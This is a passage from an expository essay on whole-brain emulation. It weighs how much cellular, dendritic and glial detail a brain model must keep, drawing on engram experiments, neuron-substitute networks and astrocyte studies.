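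This suggests that the relevant detail is finer than a whole region. It does not prove that individual cells matter, since a pulse usually excites many neurons around the electrode. The decoding studies have a similar limit. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that patterns of spikes predicted the category of a picture with average scores of 0.29 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Spikes therefore carry some information about what a person sees, but a category such as "animal" is much less information than a memory of the picture.

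The prosthesis is a functional model in one sense, because it ignores ion channels, the branches of neurons and everything else inside its black boxes. But its inputs and outputs are the spikes of individual neurons, so it is much stronger evidence that a simulation can leave out what happens inside cells than that it can leave out the cells themselves.

The model also depends on a living hippocampus. The researchers stimulated only while patients were viewing pictures and left recall to the brain. Once fitted, the model does not learn, so any lasting change takes place in the patient's own synapses. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports an average of 30 neurons per patient, a tiny sample of the millions in the hippocampus. And because the model is fitted to recordings of the patient's successful trials, the region has to work reasonably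 well before researchers can imitate it. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not be enough for someone whose memory is already badly damaged, and that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus.

### Assembling a mind from regional modules

Joining modules creates problems that testing them one at a time does not reveal. A model fitted to signals from real tissue may respond badly to the slightly different signals of another model. Errors can also build up. If a task passes through 20 modules and each is right 99% of the time, the chain is right only about 82% of the time, unless later modules correct earlier mistakes. Brains contain many loops, which could correct errors or amplify them.

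Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues introduced in 2012, is the best-known attempt to combine models of brain regions into a working whole. It has simulated counterparts of about 20 brain areas, an eye that sees small images and an arm that draws its answers. The modellers decided what each area should compute, expressed its contents as lists of numbers, and then calculated connections that would make groups of spiking neurons perform the computation. Without any change to the model, Spaun can switch between eight tasks, including recognising and copying handwritten digits, remembering lists, counting and completing simple patterns like those in intelligence tests. It also makes some human-like mistakes, such as forgetting the middle of a list more often than the beginning or end.

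Spaun contains 2.5 million point neurons, so it did not save effort by leaving out cells. But its designers wrote the functions first and then added the neurons, and the same functions could run without them. Spaun is therefore good evidence that regional modules can work together on several tasks. It is weaker evidence that the brain's regions compute the same functions, because the designers chose the functions and tasks together. The designers also built in its abilities, except in a simple task where it learns from rewards. A 2018 version with 6.6 million neurons can also follow instructions, but its range of abilities is still far narrower than a human's.

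Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015, follows the functional argument more literally. Its central hypothesis is that machine-learning programs can reproduce the functions of the brain's modules, and that connecting these programs as the brain connects its regions would produce general intelligence. Most of these functions are unknown, so the initiative has developed a method for proposing them. Researchers first map the anatomy and connections of a region. They then divide a task the region helps perform into smaller functions and assign these to parts of the region, rejecting any arrangement that would need a connection the brain lacks.

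So far, the initiative has mainly produced such designs for parts of the brain, including the hippocampal formation, and software that tests some of them. It has not assembled a system with general human ability. Anatomy can rule out a proposed function but rarely leaves only one, so two teams could assign different functions to the same region without contradicting any known connection. If the modules then learn together, some may compensate for a wrong guess about another, and the complete system could become capable even though its parts do not do what the brain's regions do. That might satisfy an engineer, but a neuroscientist could not treat the system's success as evidence that the proposed functions are correct.

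## What is lost when the cells of a region are averaged?

The main argument against region-level models is that a person's memories and skills lie in patterns of connection among particular neurons, and an average does not contain these patterns. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) explains a standard theory of how such storage could work. A model network can store a pattern of activity in its synapses, so that the pattern becomes an attractor, a state the network settles into when it starts from a similar one. Seeing half a face might then be enough to bring back the pattern for the whole face.

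Averaging can hide differences that affect behavior, as an example with four model neurons shows. Suppose learning connects neurons 1, 2 and 3 to one another, and a neuron fires when it receives at least two signals at once. If a cue later activates neurons 1 and 2, neuron 3 receives two signals and fires too. A second network has learned to connect neurons 1, 2 and 4 instead, so the same cue makes neuron 4 fire. Both networks have six one-way connections, and both go from two active neurons to three, so their averages are identical throughout. But if neuron 3 drives a muscle and neuron 4 does not, only the first network makes the animal move.

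Scale separation fails in this small example because no rule can predict the muscle's response from the averages. This shows that it can fail, but does not show how much of a real brain's behaviour depends on such details.

### How much information disappears

If 10 neurons in a group of 100 are active, the average activity is 0.1, whichever 10 they are. There are 100!/(10! × 90!), or about 1.7 × 10¹³, possible patterns, and specifying one takes about 44 bits. The average discards all 44 bits and keeps only the number of active cells, which conveys less than 7 bits even if every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Averaging a larger group discards more. If 300 of the 8,000 excitatory cells fire at once in the circuit behind the 68-region model, specifying which 300 takes about 1,840 bits.

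These figures are upper limits on how much information matters. If the rest of the brain responded identically to a million patterns, the differences among them would not affect behaviour. If the patterns of 100 neurons fell into such groups of a million, only about 24 of the 44 bits would matter.

A similar calculation applies to connections. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* describes a map by Glasser and colleagues with 180 areas in each hemisphere. If each of the 360 areas sent a connection to every other, there would be 129,240 directed connections. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives the human cortex about 100 trillion spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. That is roughly 770 million spines for each possible connection between areas, though many of their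 synapses link cells within one area. At the density given in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, one cubic millimetre of cortex contains 660 million synapses, about 5,000 times the number of possible connections in the entire map.

How much each synapse can store is less certain. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses in rat hippocampus that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had experienced the same activity, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely activity sets a synapse's size. Size closely tracks strength, and the differences were small enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses could hold about 59 terabytes. The regional map would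 take half a megabyte, even with 32 bits for each connection.

A network can't necessarily use all that capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what a network can store and retrieve through its own firing. But the exact figure hardly matters here, because even if each synapse contributed only a hundredth of a bit, the cortex would still store about 240,000 times as much as the map.

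### Can a single neuron change what an animal does?

Sandberg and Bostrom raised this difficulty when they introduced scale separation. They cited an experiment by Houweling and Brecht as evidence that very small disturbances can sometimes grow until they change behaviour.

*What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes experiments in which rats learned to report weak electrical pulses in the cortex by licking. Once the rats could detect small currents, the experimenters mixed in trials that stimulated only one neuron in the area that receives signals from the whiskers. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) report in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* that about 14 extra spikes in one neuron had a detectable effect in about 5% of trials. Stimulating excitatory cells made the rats only slightly more likely to respond, while stimulating inhibitory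 cells had much stronger effects.

Later work showed that the effect depends on the cell and the region. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single neurons in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex, and the rats responded no more often than without stimulation. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) found that an excitatory neuron's effect in the cortex was related to how it responded to whisker touch. The paper concluded that detection depends disproportionately on inhibitory neurons and on responsive neurons in the deep layers.

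Stimulating a single cell seems to affect few other cells, and some types more often than others. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes experiments on mouse visual cortex in which single-cell stimulation activated 20 of 1,152 excitatory cells but 5 of 17 inhibitory cells of one type. Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated 17 neurons in two anaesthetised rats while recording from 630 nearby units. The firing of 50 units changed, compared with about 32 expected by chance, and more of them slowed down than sped up.

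These results surprised researchers who thought the cortex was so noisy that only averages over large populations could carry information. But a noisy network can be sensitive to one cell. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, simulated a random network and added a simple detector. The detector matched the rats' detection rates if it gave slightly more weight to certain neurons, a bias that stood in for the effect of training.

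Single-neuron stimulation is fairly weak evidence against regional models. An effect in 5% of trials means that a model without it would get most trials right. Sandberg and Bostrom's less strict test of emulation also allows a model to differ from the brain by as much as noise makes the brain itself vary. In addition, the experiment used rats trained to notice unusual activity in one small area.

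In a more precise experiment, reported in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) gave mice genes that made neurons respond to light and glow when active. The mice learned to lick for sugar water when light activated their cortex. The researchers then aimed light at chosen sets of 5 to 200 neurons and checked how many became active. Mice began to detect the stimulation at about 14 active neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. The detection threshold fell as the mice learned.

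Because the groups were arbitrary, this experiment shows sensitivity to how many cells fire, not to which ones. An average over a small enough patch could reflect that number. But in a patch of 20,000 neurons, 14 extra active cells are 0.07% of the total. Neighbouring neurons also became less active as the targets fired, which kept the balance between activation and suppression near normal. So the patch's average may have changed very little even though the mouse's behaviour changed a lot.

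### Reactivating the cells of a memory

Experiments on memory provide stronger evidence, because they compare different cells in the same region. An engram is the physical trace of a memory. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues used mice whose neurons could make a light-sensitive protein when active. A drug in the food blocked this, so removing it for a day or two let the researchers tag only the cells active in that period. They tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one setting.

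The mice spent five days in a safe box, where the light had little effect. The researchers then stopped the drug, gave the mice electric shocks paired with a tone in a different box, and restarted the drug. They returned the mice to the safe box, switched the light on and off, and measured how much of the time the mice froze, a sign of fear.

| What the researchers tagged | Mice | Freezing in the safe box with the light on |
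|---|---|---|
| Cells active around the shocks, on one side of the brain | 12 | About 15% |
| The same, but with one day off the drug instead of two | 5 | About 25% |
| Cells active around the shocks, on both sides | 6 | About 35% |
| Cells active in the same box without shocks | 12 | No increase |
| Cells active in a third box, before shocks elsewhere | 5 | No significant increase |
| Cells active around the shocks, but without the light-sensitive protein | 12 | No increase |

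For comparison, mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when they return to a box where they received shocks.

The mice that never received shocks had a similar share of tagged cells to the first group, but they are an imperfect control because they had no fear memory to recall. The mice with cells tagged in a third box are a better control because they did have a fear memory. The light also activated cells in the same region of their brains, but these cells overlapped with the ones active during the shocks only as much as chance would predict. This group was small, but a similar group that received the shocks first gave the same result.

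In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) then used tagged cells to change what mice had learned. They tagged cells while the mice were in one box and reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in another. Afterwards the mice froze in the first box, where they had never been shocked. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, this worked with cells in the dentate gyrus but not with cells in CA1. The same review describes an experiment in which stimulating tagged cells let adult mice recover memories from infancy that they had apparently forgotten. A memory can therefore be present in the wiring even when it has no visible effect on behaviour.

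Other experiments removed or silenced cells instead of activating them. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes two studies of the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Researchers made certain neurons more likely to take part in a new fear memory. Killing those neurons afterwards blocked the fear response. Temporarily silencing them with a drug weakened the response, which was normal again in tests without the drug.

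Newer methods can tag cells active within a window of a few seconds. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, separately tagged CA1 cells active before a shock, during it, while the mouse froze, or between bouts of freezing. The share of tagged cells was similar in all four groups of 8 to 14 mice. Reactivating the "shock" or "freezing" cells caused fear in a neutral box, but reactivating the other two kinds did not. Inhibiting the "shock" or "freezing" cells also reduced fear in the box where the mice had received the shocks. The number of tagged cells did not predict the size of the effect.

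In *Acute Disruption of the Dorsal Hippocampus Impairs the Encoding and Retrieval*, mice learned to fear a tone, and activating CA1's excitatory cells indiscriminately during the next day's test impaired their recall. Timing also matters. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* notes that pulses at 4 per second reactivate memory cells in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex more effectively than pulses at 20 per second. The study's main finding was that the cells of a single memory are spread across many regions. A regional model could represent which regions take part, but not which cells within each one.

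Together these experiments are strong evidence that the average activity of the hippocampus does not determine which memory a mouse recalls. They don't show that every cell matters individually, because the light activated whole groups of cells at once, and freezing is a simple response that reveals little about what the mouse remembers.

### Why learning is harder to average

Learning depends on which cells are active together, so averaging damages it even more than it damages a description of momentary activity. Suppose that regions A and B have 100 neurons each, and that every neuron in A connects to every neuron in B, making 10,000 synapses. The synapse from neuron *i* to neuron *j* changes by a simple rule:

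*Δw*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a silent one. A synapse therefore gains one unit of strength only if the neurons at both ends are active. If a face activates 10 neurons in A while a name activates 10 in B, 100 synapses gain one unit each.

An averaged model can get the average change in synaptic strength exactly right and still behave very differently from the detailed network. Multiplying the activities of the two regions, 0.1 each, gives a change of 0.01 per synapse, the same average as 100 units spread over 10,000 synapses. The detailed network has learned the name, because showing the face again sends 10 extra units of input to each neuron for that name and none to the other 90 neurons in B. A face that activates 10 other neurons in A sends no extra input. In the averaged model, any face sends an extra 0.1 units to every neuron in B, so the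 model has become slightly more excitable but has not learned which name goes with the face.

The same problem prevents researchers from working backwards from averages to the learning rule. At least three rules would raise the average strength by 0.01 in this example:

- Add one unit to the 100 synapses between active neurons.
- Add 0.01 units to all 10,000 synapses.
- Add one unit to 300 synapses chosen at random and subtract one from 200 others.

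Only the first rule stores the association. Experiments with other levels of activity could rule out some alternatives, but a rule that strengthened the right number of synapses at random would always produce the correct average. Brain scans average over far more cells than this, so the same scan could fit many different rules for synapses. Watching the synapses directly is also difficult, because the microscopes that can map every synapse in a piece of tissue work only on dead samples and capture only one moment.

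Some evidence suggests that learning changes the variety of synapses and not only their average strength. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* used entropy, a measure of variety, to describe the synaptic inputs of CA1 neurons in rats. It estimated that total entropy in the upper part of CA1 rose from 5.2 million to 42.1 million bits within ten minutes of training. These bits measure the spread of synaptic strengths, not how much the rats remembered. But the rats learned less well when researchers blocked the increase in variety.

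Memories also keep changing after the event. In *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation*, mice still froze in a neutral box 5 hours after shock training, but by 12 hours their fear was specific to the place where they had been shocked. A model that learns has to reproduce such changes over hours and days. Its errors can accumulate, because a mistake in a learning rule alters the connections that produce all later activity, while a small mistake in momentary activity may fade within seconds.

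### Activity that varies along a few dimensions

Defenders of simpler models reasonably reply that most of the patterns of momentary activity counted above may never occur, because neurons in a network influence one another. If the activity of 100 neurons always follows from three underlying quantities, a model could track those three instead of each neuron.

*Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (Jou, Hurtado and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from the hippocampus. The researchers tagged CA1 neurons in mice and later stimulated them with light while recording from many cells. Untagged cells also adjusted their firing, and cells that normally fired together mostly continued to do so. Cells that signal the mouse's location kept their preferred places. Compressed into three dimensions, the activity had much the same shape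 during stimulation as before. If the light had simply imposed its own pattern, this normal activity should have broken down.

The stimulation could still bring back a memory. Seven mice had cells tagged while they learned to avoid part of an arena. When the light was on, they later avoided the corresponding part of a neutral arena. Six mice with cells tagged in the neutral arena did not, and neither did four mice without the light-sensitive protein. Jou and colleagues also simulated a network that had learned locations on a circular track. Stimulating up to 30% of its excitatory cells disturbed its representation of location only about 20% of the time.

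The network apparently responds to crude stimulation by producing one of its own familiar patterns. This weakens the idea that a memory is just a list of cells to switch on, and suggests that a model needn't reproduce every spike. But averaging can lose information even when the activity of a region varies along only a few dimensions. Suppose a quantity *y* raises the firing of half the neurons in a region and lowers the firing of the other half by the same amount. Then the average stays the same even though *y* has a large effect on the pattern. To recover *y*, a modeller has to know how each neuron responds to it.

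The number of dimensions also depends on how much behaviour an experiment covers, and a mouse on a circular track does very little. A person who knows 10,000 faces recognises only one at a time, and about 13 bits are enough to identify it. But a model of that person has to contain all 10,000 faces, so activity that looks simple at any moment may depend on a very large number of connections.

### Noise and lost cells

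Another reply is that single neurons are unreliable, so the brain must average over them anyway. Knauer and Stüttgen note that a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies a lot from trial to trial. In one study they cite, small groups of neurons in rats were seven times better than single neurons at identifying which whisker had moved.

Averaging over a few similar cells is different from averaging over a region, however. If *n* neurons carry the same signal with noise of variance *σ*², and the noise in each pair has correlation *ρ*, the noise in their average has variance

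*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With *ρ* at 0.1, averaging over 100 neurons reduces the variance to about 0.11*σ*², but no number of neurons can reduce it below 0.1*σ*². Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first hundred cells. This agrees with the theoretical work that Knauer and Stüttgen cite, in which correlated firing limits the useful size of a group. Adding cells that carry different signals makes the average less useful, because averaging then removes signal along with noise.

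Brain damage seems to support the regional view more directly, because people can lose considerable brain tissue and still think and speak. In early experiments, the psychologist Karl Lashley damaged various parts of rats' cortex and tested the animals in mazes. He concluded that memories are spread throughout the cortex rather than confined to particular places (recounted in Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014, *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*).

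A system can tolerate damage without storing its information as an average. A QR code may remain readable when part of it is missing because it stores its message redundantly, but nobody could read the message from the code's average shade of grey. Similarly, when some cells in an attractor network die, the remaining cells of a pattern can reactivate one another. Tolerance of damage also varies across the brain. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby areas from Henry Molaison in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form new memories of events.

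The brain's tolerance of damage supports the case for brain emulation in general, because it suggests that a cellular model could work despite many random errors. But averaging is much more systematic than the loss of random cells, because it removes the differences among all the cells in a region at once.

### Dividing a region into smaller populations

A modeller can avoid some of the loss by splitting each region into several populations. Wong and Wang's model of decisions works because it has separate populations for leftward and rightward motion. A model of Liu's experiment could put the tagged cells in one population and the rest in another, and it would correctly predict that only the tagged cells cause freezing.

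This works well when the modeller knows in advance which distinctions matter. Memories are harder because a new memory can include cells from any existing population, and one cell can belong to several memories. Two memories give four kinds of cell: those in both, those in neither, those in only the first and those in only the second. Each further memory doubles the number. With 28 memories there are about 268 million possible kinds, more than the 235 million neurons in an average region of the 68-region model. Few cells would belong to many of these memories, so a modeller could merge or ignore most of the kinds, but a person has far more than 28 memories.

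Even dividing a region's cells into the right populations and averaging each one may not be enough. In the preprint of their study, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2025) also recorded from CA1 while mice remembered the shocks. The four groups of cells did not differ in their overall activity during recall, but pairs of "freezing" cells continued to fire together, while pairs in the other groups did not. A model that kept only the average activity of each group would not have captured this difference.

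Averaging over smaller populations preserves more information. But even with a thousand neurons per population, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's finest region-level model, the average would discard about 460 bits per population if a tenth of the cells were active. The loss would disappear only if each population contained a single neuron, which would make it a cellular-level model.

### Starting without any memories

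The most promising reply to the information-loss argument is to build a species-generic emulation, which doesn't need any particular person's memories. Its builders could ignore the contents of 100 trillion synapses, reproduce the general organisation of a human brain, and let the model learn from experience, as a child does. This answers much of the argument, because nobody has to recover information that the model can learn.

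But it makes the ability to learn essential, and the standard region-level equations cannot learn because their connection strengths are fixed. If the modeller let all 129,240 connections of the 360-area map change with experience, the model could learn that one area should influence another more strongly, but it would have only about half a megabyte to store everything it learned. Kurzweil's rough estimate of what a person knows, 10¹³ bits, is over two million times larger. Mean-field equations with plasticity don't solve the problem either if they leave out which synapses have become strong.

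The builders would therefore have to give each region a component that can store many separate associations, though it need not be a biological neuron. Artificial neural networks learn a great deal without closely imitating cells, but they do it by adjusting millions or billions of individual weights, which is the kind of detail that averaging removes. A model with such a network in each region could be a serious candidate for general human ability. To count as a species-generic emulation as well, it would have to learn by the same internal dynamics as a human brain, which cannot be identified from averaged recordings alone.

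## How much detail inside neurons and glia has to be kept?

A model that represents every neuron avoids the losses from averaging over cells, but it still has to simplify the cells themselves. A neuron has thousands of ion channels, proteins that change over hours, and a branching shape, and it works among glia and diffusing chemicals. If modellers can reduce all this to a few numbers per cell, the brain has scale separation just below the level of the cell, even though it seems to have none just above. If they can't, a cellular model also loses details that matter.

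### From a point to a tree

A point neuron has a single voltage, so an input has the same effect wherever it arrives on the cell. Each input changes the voltage by a fixed amount, and the effect fades over tens of milliseconds.

Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body. A compartment model divides this tree into segments. The voltage *V*ₖ of segment *k* follows

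*C*ₖ d*V*ₖ/d*t* = *I*ₖ + Σⱼ *g*ₖⱼ(*V*ⱼ − *V*ₖ)

where *C*ₖ is the segment's capacity to hold charge, *I*ₖ is the current through its own channels and synapses, and *g*ₖⱼ measures how easily current flows in from a neighbouring segment *j*. A detailed model has hundreds of such segments, each with several kinds of channel.

Location matters mainly because of NMDA receptors. They pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so synapses that are active close together strengthen one another's effects. Suppose one input alone adds 0.2 millivolts at the cell body, the cell needs 6 millivolts to fire, and 20 simultaneous inputs on one branch set off a local surge that adds 8 millivolts at the cell body. Those 20 inputs make the cell fire. If they are split evenly between two branches, they set off no surge and add only 4 millivolts, so the cell doesn't fire. A point neuron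 would add the inputs up to 4 millivolts in both cases.

Some dendrites can also do things that no point neuron can. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes human dendrites that produce a calcium spike in response to input X or input Y but not to both. This is the "exclusive or" operation, which textbooks use to show the limits of a single artificial neuron. A point neuron that fires in response to either input alone must also fire in response to both, because excitation adds up. The dendrites' calcium spikes, by contrast, are strongest when the input just reaches threshold and weaker when the input is greater, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, another review.

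A few point neurons wired together can also compute "exclusive or". So networks of point neurons can compute anything that dendrites can, but replacing one real cell with several point neurons changes the network's wiring. The practical question is how large the replacement has to be.

### Imitating one neuron with an artificial network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) gave the best-known answer in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They took a compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex, sent random spikes to its synapses, and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output from its input, millisecond by millisecond.

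As a check, the researchers first imitated a point neuron with 100 synapses, for which a network with one hidden unit was enough. For the layer 5 cell, they needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. This network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, describes the result as equivalent to 600 to 900 artificial point neurons per cortical neuron.

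Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the compartment model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it equally well. A point neuron required only a single unit, so other features of the cell contribute too.

People often quote the result as proof that one neuron is as powerful as a deep network, but Beniaguev and colleagues called the size an upper bound, since a smaller network might do the same job. One soon did. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained a different design on the same data:

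| Substitute for the layer 5 neuron | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|
| Layered network of the kind Beniaguev and colleagues used | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with internal memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with neighbouring synapses summed by branch | 8,000 |

All four predicted spikes to the same standard of accuracy. The layered network had no memory, so it had to work out the cell's condition afresh from a long stretch of past input. The newer design needed about 20 internal quantities that fade at different speeds, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do. It also needed to combine its inputs in a strongly nonlinear way, and became clearly worse when Spieler and colleagues simplified that step.

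The figure of 20 is more informative than the parameter counts because it means that 20 numbers, together with the incoming spikes, are almost enough to predict what a model with thousands of equations will do next. This is scale separation inside a cell, and it does not simplify the connections between cells.

The substitutes are limited because they imitate a computer model of a neuron, so they lack whatever that model omits. They also imitate a cell that does not learn. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested that learning changes only a cell's synapses and leaves the rest of its input-output rule fixed. If so, one substitute could stand in for many cells of the same type. But Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that experience can also change dendritic branches. If those changes store anything important, each cell needs some adjustable parameters of its own beyond its synapses.

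### When a good fit misses the spikes

Accuracy scores can also make a substitute look better than it is. Suppose a neuron fires once a second, and its substitute produces a false spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds when the real one is silent. Even this low error rate amounts to about two false spikes a second, twice the number of real ones.

Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found a related problem in a detailed model of a CA1 neuron from the hippocampus. They gave it 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, imitating those the neuron would receive as an animal ran round a track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body, but its errors were concentrated near the firing threshold, where they are most likely to change whether the neuron fires.

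The simple model was missing brief sodium spikes that begin in the dendrites. These cause only small voltage changes at the cell body but strongly influence when the cell fires. With dendritic sodium channels blocked, one simple unit predicted the voltage well. To predict the sodium channels' contribution, Kim and colleagues needed several units with their own dynamics, matched to the clusters of synapses on the dendritic tree, and these still explained less than 70% of the variance in that contribution. The usual score for spike prediction, which Beniaguev's and Spieler's teams used, did not distinguish between predictions made with and without the dendritic spikes, because it is dominated by the many moments when the cell does not fire.

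A modeller can simplify dendrites a great deal, but has to test the simplification on spike timing as well as average voltage. Whether a timing error matters depends on the rest of the network. Because some synapses change according to the order of spikes, a small error might have little effect on current activity but still alter what the network learns.

### Swapping the cells inside a network

The Allen Institute has tested simpler cells in whole circuits. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes the institute's model of the mouse primary visual cortex, which has about 230,000 neurons in 17 classes. The modellers built two versions with the same cell positions and individual connections. In the first, the central 50,000 neurons were compartment models, and in the second, every neuron was a point neuron. Both versions produced firing rates and preferences for the direction of movement similar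 to those recorded in mice, but the point version needed thousands of times less processor time.

An earlier model covered one layer of the same area with 45,000 neurons. Replacing its detailed cells with point neurons gave qualitatively similar results, according to the Allen Institute's *Layer IV model of mouse primary visual cortex*. But in the version with the crudest synapses, neurons became too selective for the orientation of lines, and a fast rhythm called the gamma oscillation largely disappeared. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, the paper on the model, stresses that the rules for which neurons connect to which are critical to matching real responses.

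This is encouraging for point neurons, but parameters such as synaptic strength mean different things in the two kinds of model, so the modellers have to set them separately for each. The comparison shows that point neurons can reproduce these measurements after tuning, but it doesn't show that dendrites contribute nothing. It also covers only a few seconds of vision. The main contribution of dendrites might be to determine which synapses change, and neither comparison tested that.

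### Astrocytes and the fish that gives up

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Each one has its own territory and touches thousands of synapses. Astrocytes clear away used transmitter and regulate the potassium around neurons. They do not fire spikes, but the calcium inside them rises and falls, and they can release substances that affect neurons.

For a long time researchers could treat all this as housekeeping, but an experiment that Yu Mu and colleagues published in 2019 made that harder. Larval zebrafish swim to hold their position when the scene below them moves. The team projected a virtual scene that stopped responding to the fish's swimming, and the fish struggled for a while and then gave up. Neurons that release norepinephrine, a neuromodulator, responded to each failed attempt, and calcium built up in the astrocytes as failures accumulated.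 The astrocytes then suppressed swimming. According to Janelia, the research campus where the team worked, normal fish rarely paused, but fish with overactive astrocytes were passive more than half the time.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the next steps. Norepinephrine first makes the fish swim harder, an effect that doesn't require astrocytes. It also raises calcium in the astrocytes, which then release ATP. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which excites neurons that stop the fish from swimming for tens of seconds. When the researchers gave astrocytes a pump that removes calcium, the fish gave up for shorter periods. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made the fish less passive. Activating astrocytes caused ATP release even when a drug had silenced the neurons,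 so the ATP probably didn't come from neurons.

This is strong evidence that a model of the fish must include what its astrocytes do. It is not evidence that the model must include each astrocyte. Calcium and ATP rose throughout the hindbrain, so a single number *a* might be enough:

d*a*/d*t* = −*a*/*τ* + *f*

Here *f* is the rate of failed attempts, and the fish stops when *a* reaches a threshold. If, for illustration, *τ* is 20 seconds and the threshold is 10, a fish that fails once a second stops after about 14 seconds, while one that fails every two seconds approaches the threshold but never reaches it. A region-level model could easily include such an equation.

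*A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, a study of how zebrafish respond to low oxygen, also points to a broad signal. Destroying the same group of norepinephrine neurons reduced the responses of many populations of astrocytes.

*Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*, a review, describes the best evidence in this field as coming from experiments that observe astrocyte calcium in an awake animal, reduce it with a genetic change confined to astrocytes, and look for effects on circuits or behaviour. Such experiments can show that astrocytes matter, but showing that individual astrocytes matter would require activating different sets of them in the same region, with the same total calcium, and getting different behaviour, as the engram experiments did for neurons.

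### Could astrocytes store memories?

One theory, if correct, would require much more detail. In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov proposed that memories might be stored partly in the connections among an astrocyte's branches. In their model, each branch senses activity at one synapse and adjusts that synapse. Calcium moving between branches lets activity at one synapse influence another.

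Links between synapses are attractive because they could increase the number of memories a network can store. A network of *N* neurons has up to *N*² synapses, but up to *N*⁴ possible links between pairs of synapses. If learning can set those links precisely, capacity grows roughly as the cube of *N*, whereas in a classic attractor network it grows only in proportion to *N*. Doubling the number of neurons would then multiply capacity by about eight instead of two.

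If brains work this way, averaging an astrocyte's calcium would destroy memories just as averaging neurons does, and a complete map of synapses would miss part of what a person knows. But this is a mathematical result about what such a network could do if the strengths of calcium transport between branches were adjustable, lasting and specific, which experiments have not established. For now, it is a reason to record glia when scanning a brain, but only weak evidence that an emulation without individual astrocytes would fail.

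### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin raise a similar question because they can spread through tissue instead of acting at a single synapse. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum used this to attack brain emulation in *Everything and More* (2022). He argues, roughly, that emulation looks feasible because it seems to need only a wiring diagram and no theory of the mind, but that the diagram is not enough because differences below the level of neurons also have psychological effects. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without altering a single connection. Hormones such as testosterone, which an anatomical diagram also leaves out, affect behaviour. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation.

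Mandelbaum concludes that either consciousness depends on our particular biology, or the mind's functional parts lie below the neuron, perhaps far below. In the second case, emulation would need much more data and lose most of its appeal. He adds that an emulation without normal feelings might have no motivation, and so might not do anything.

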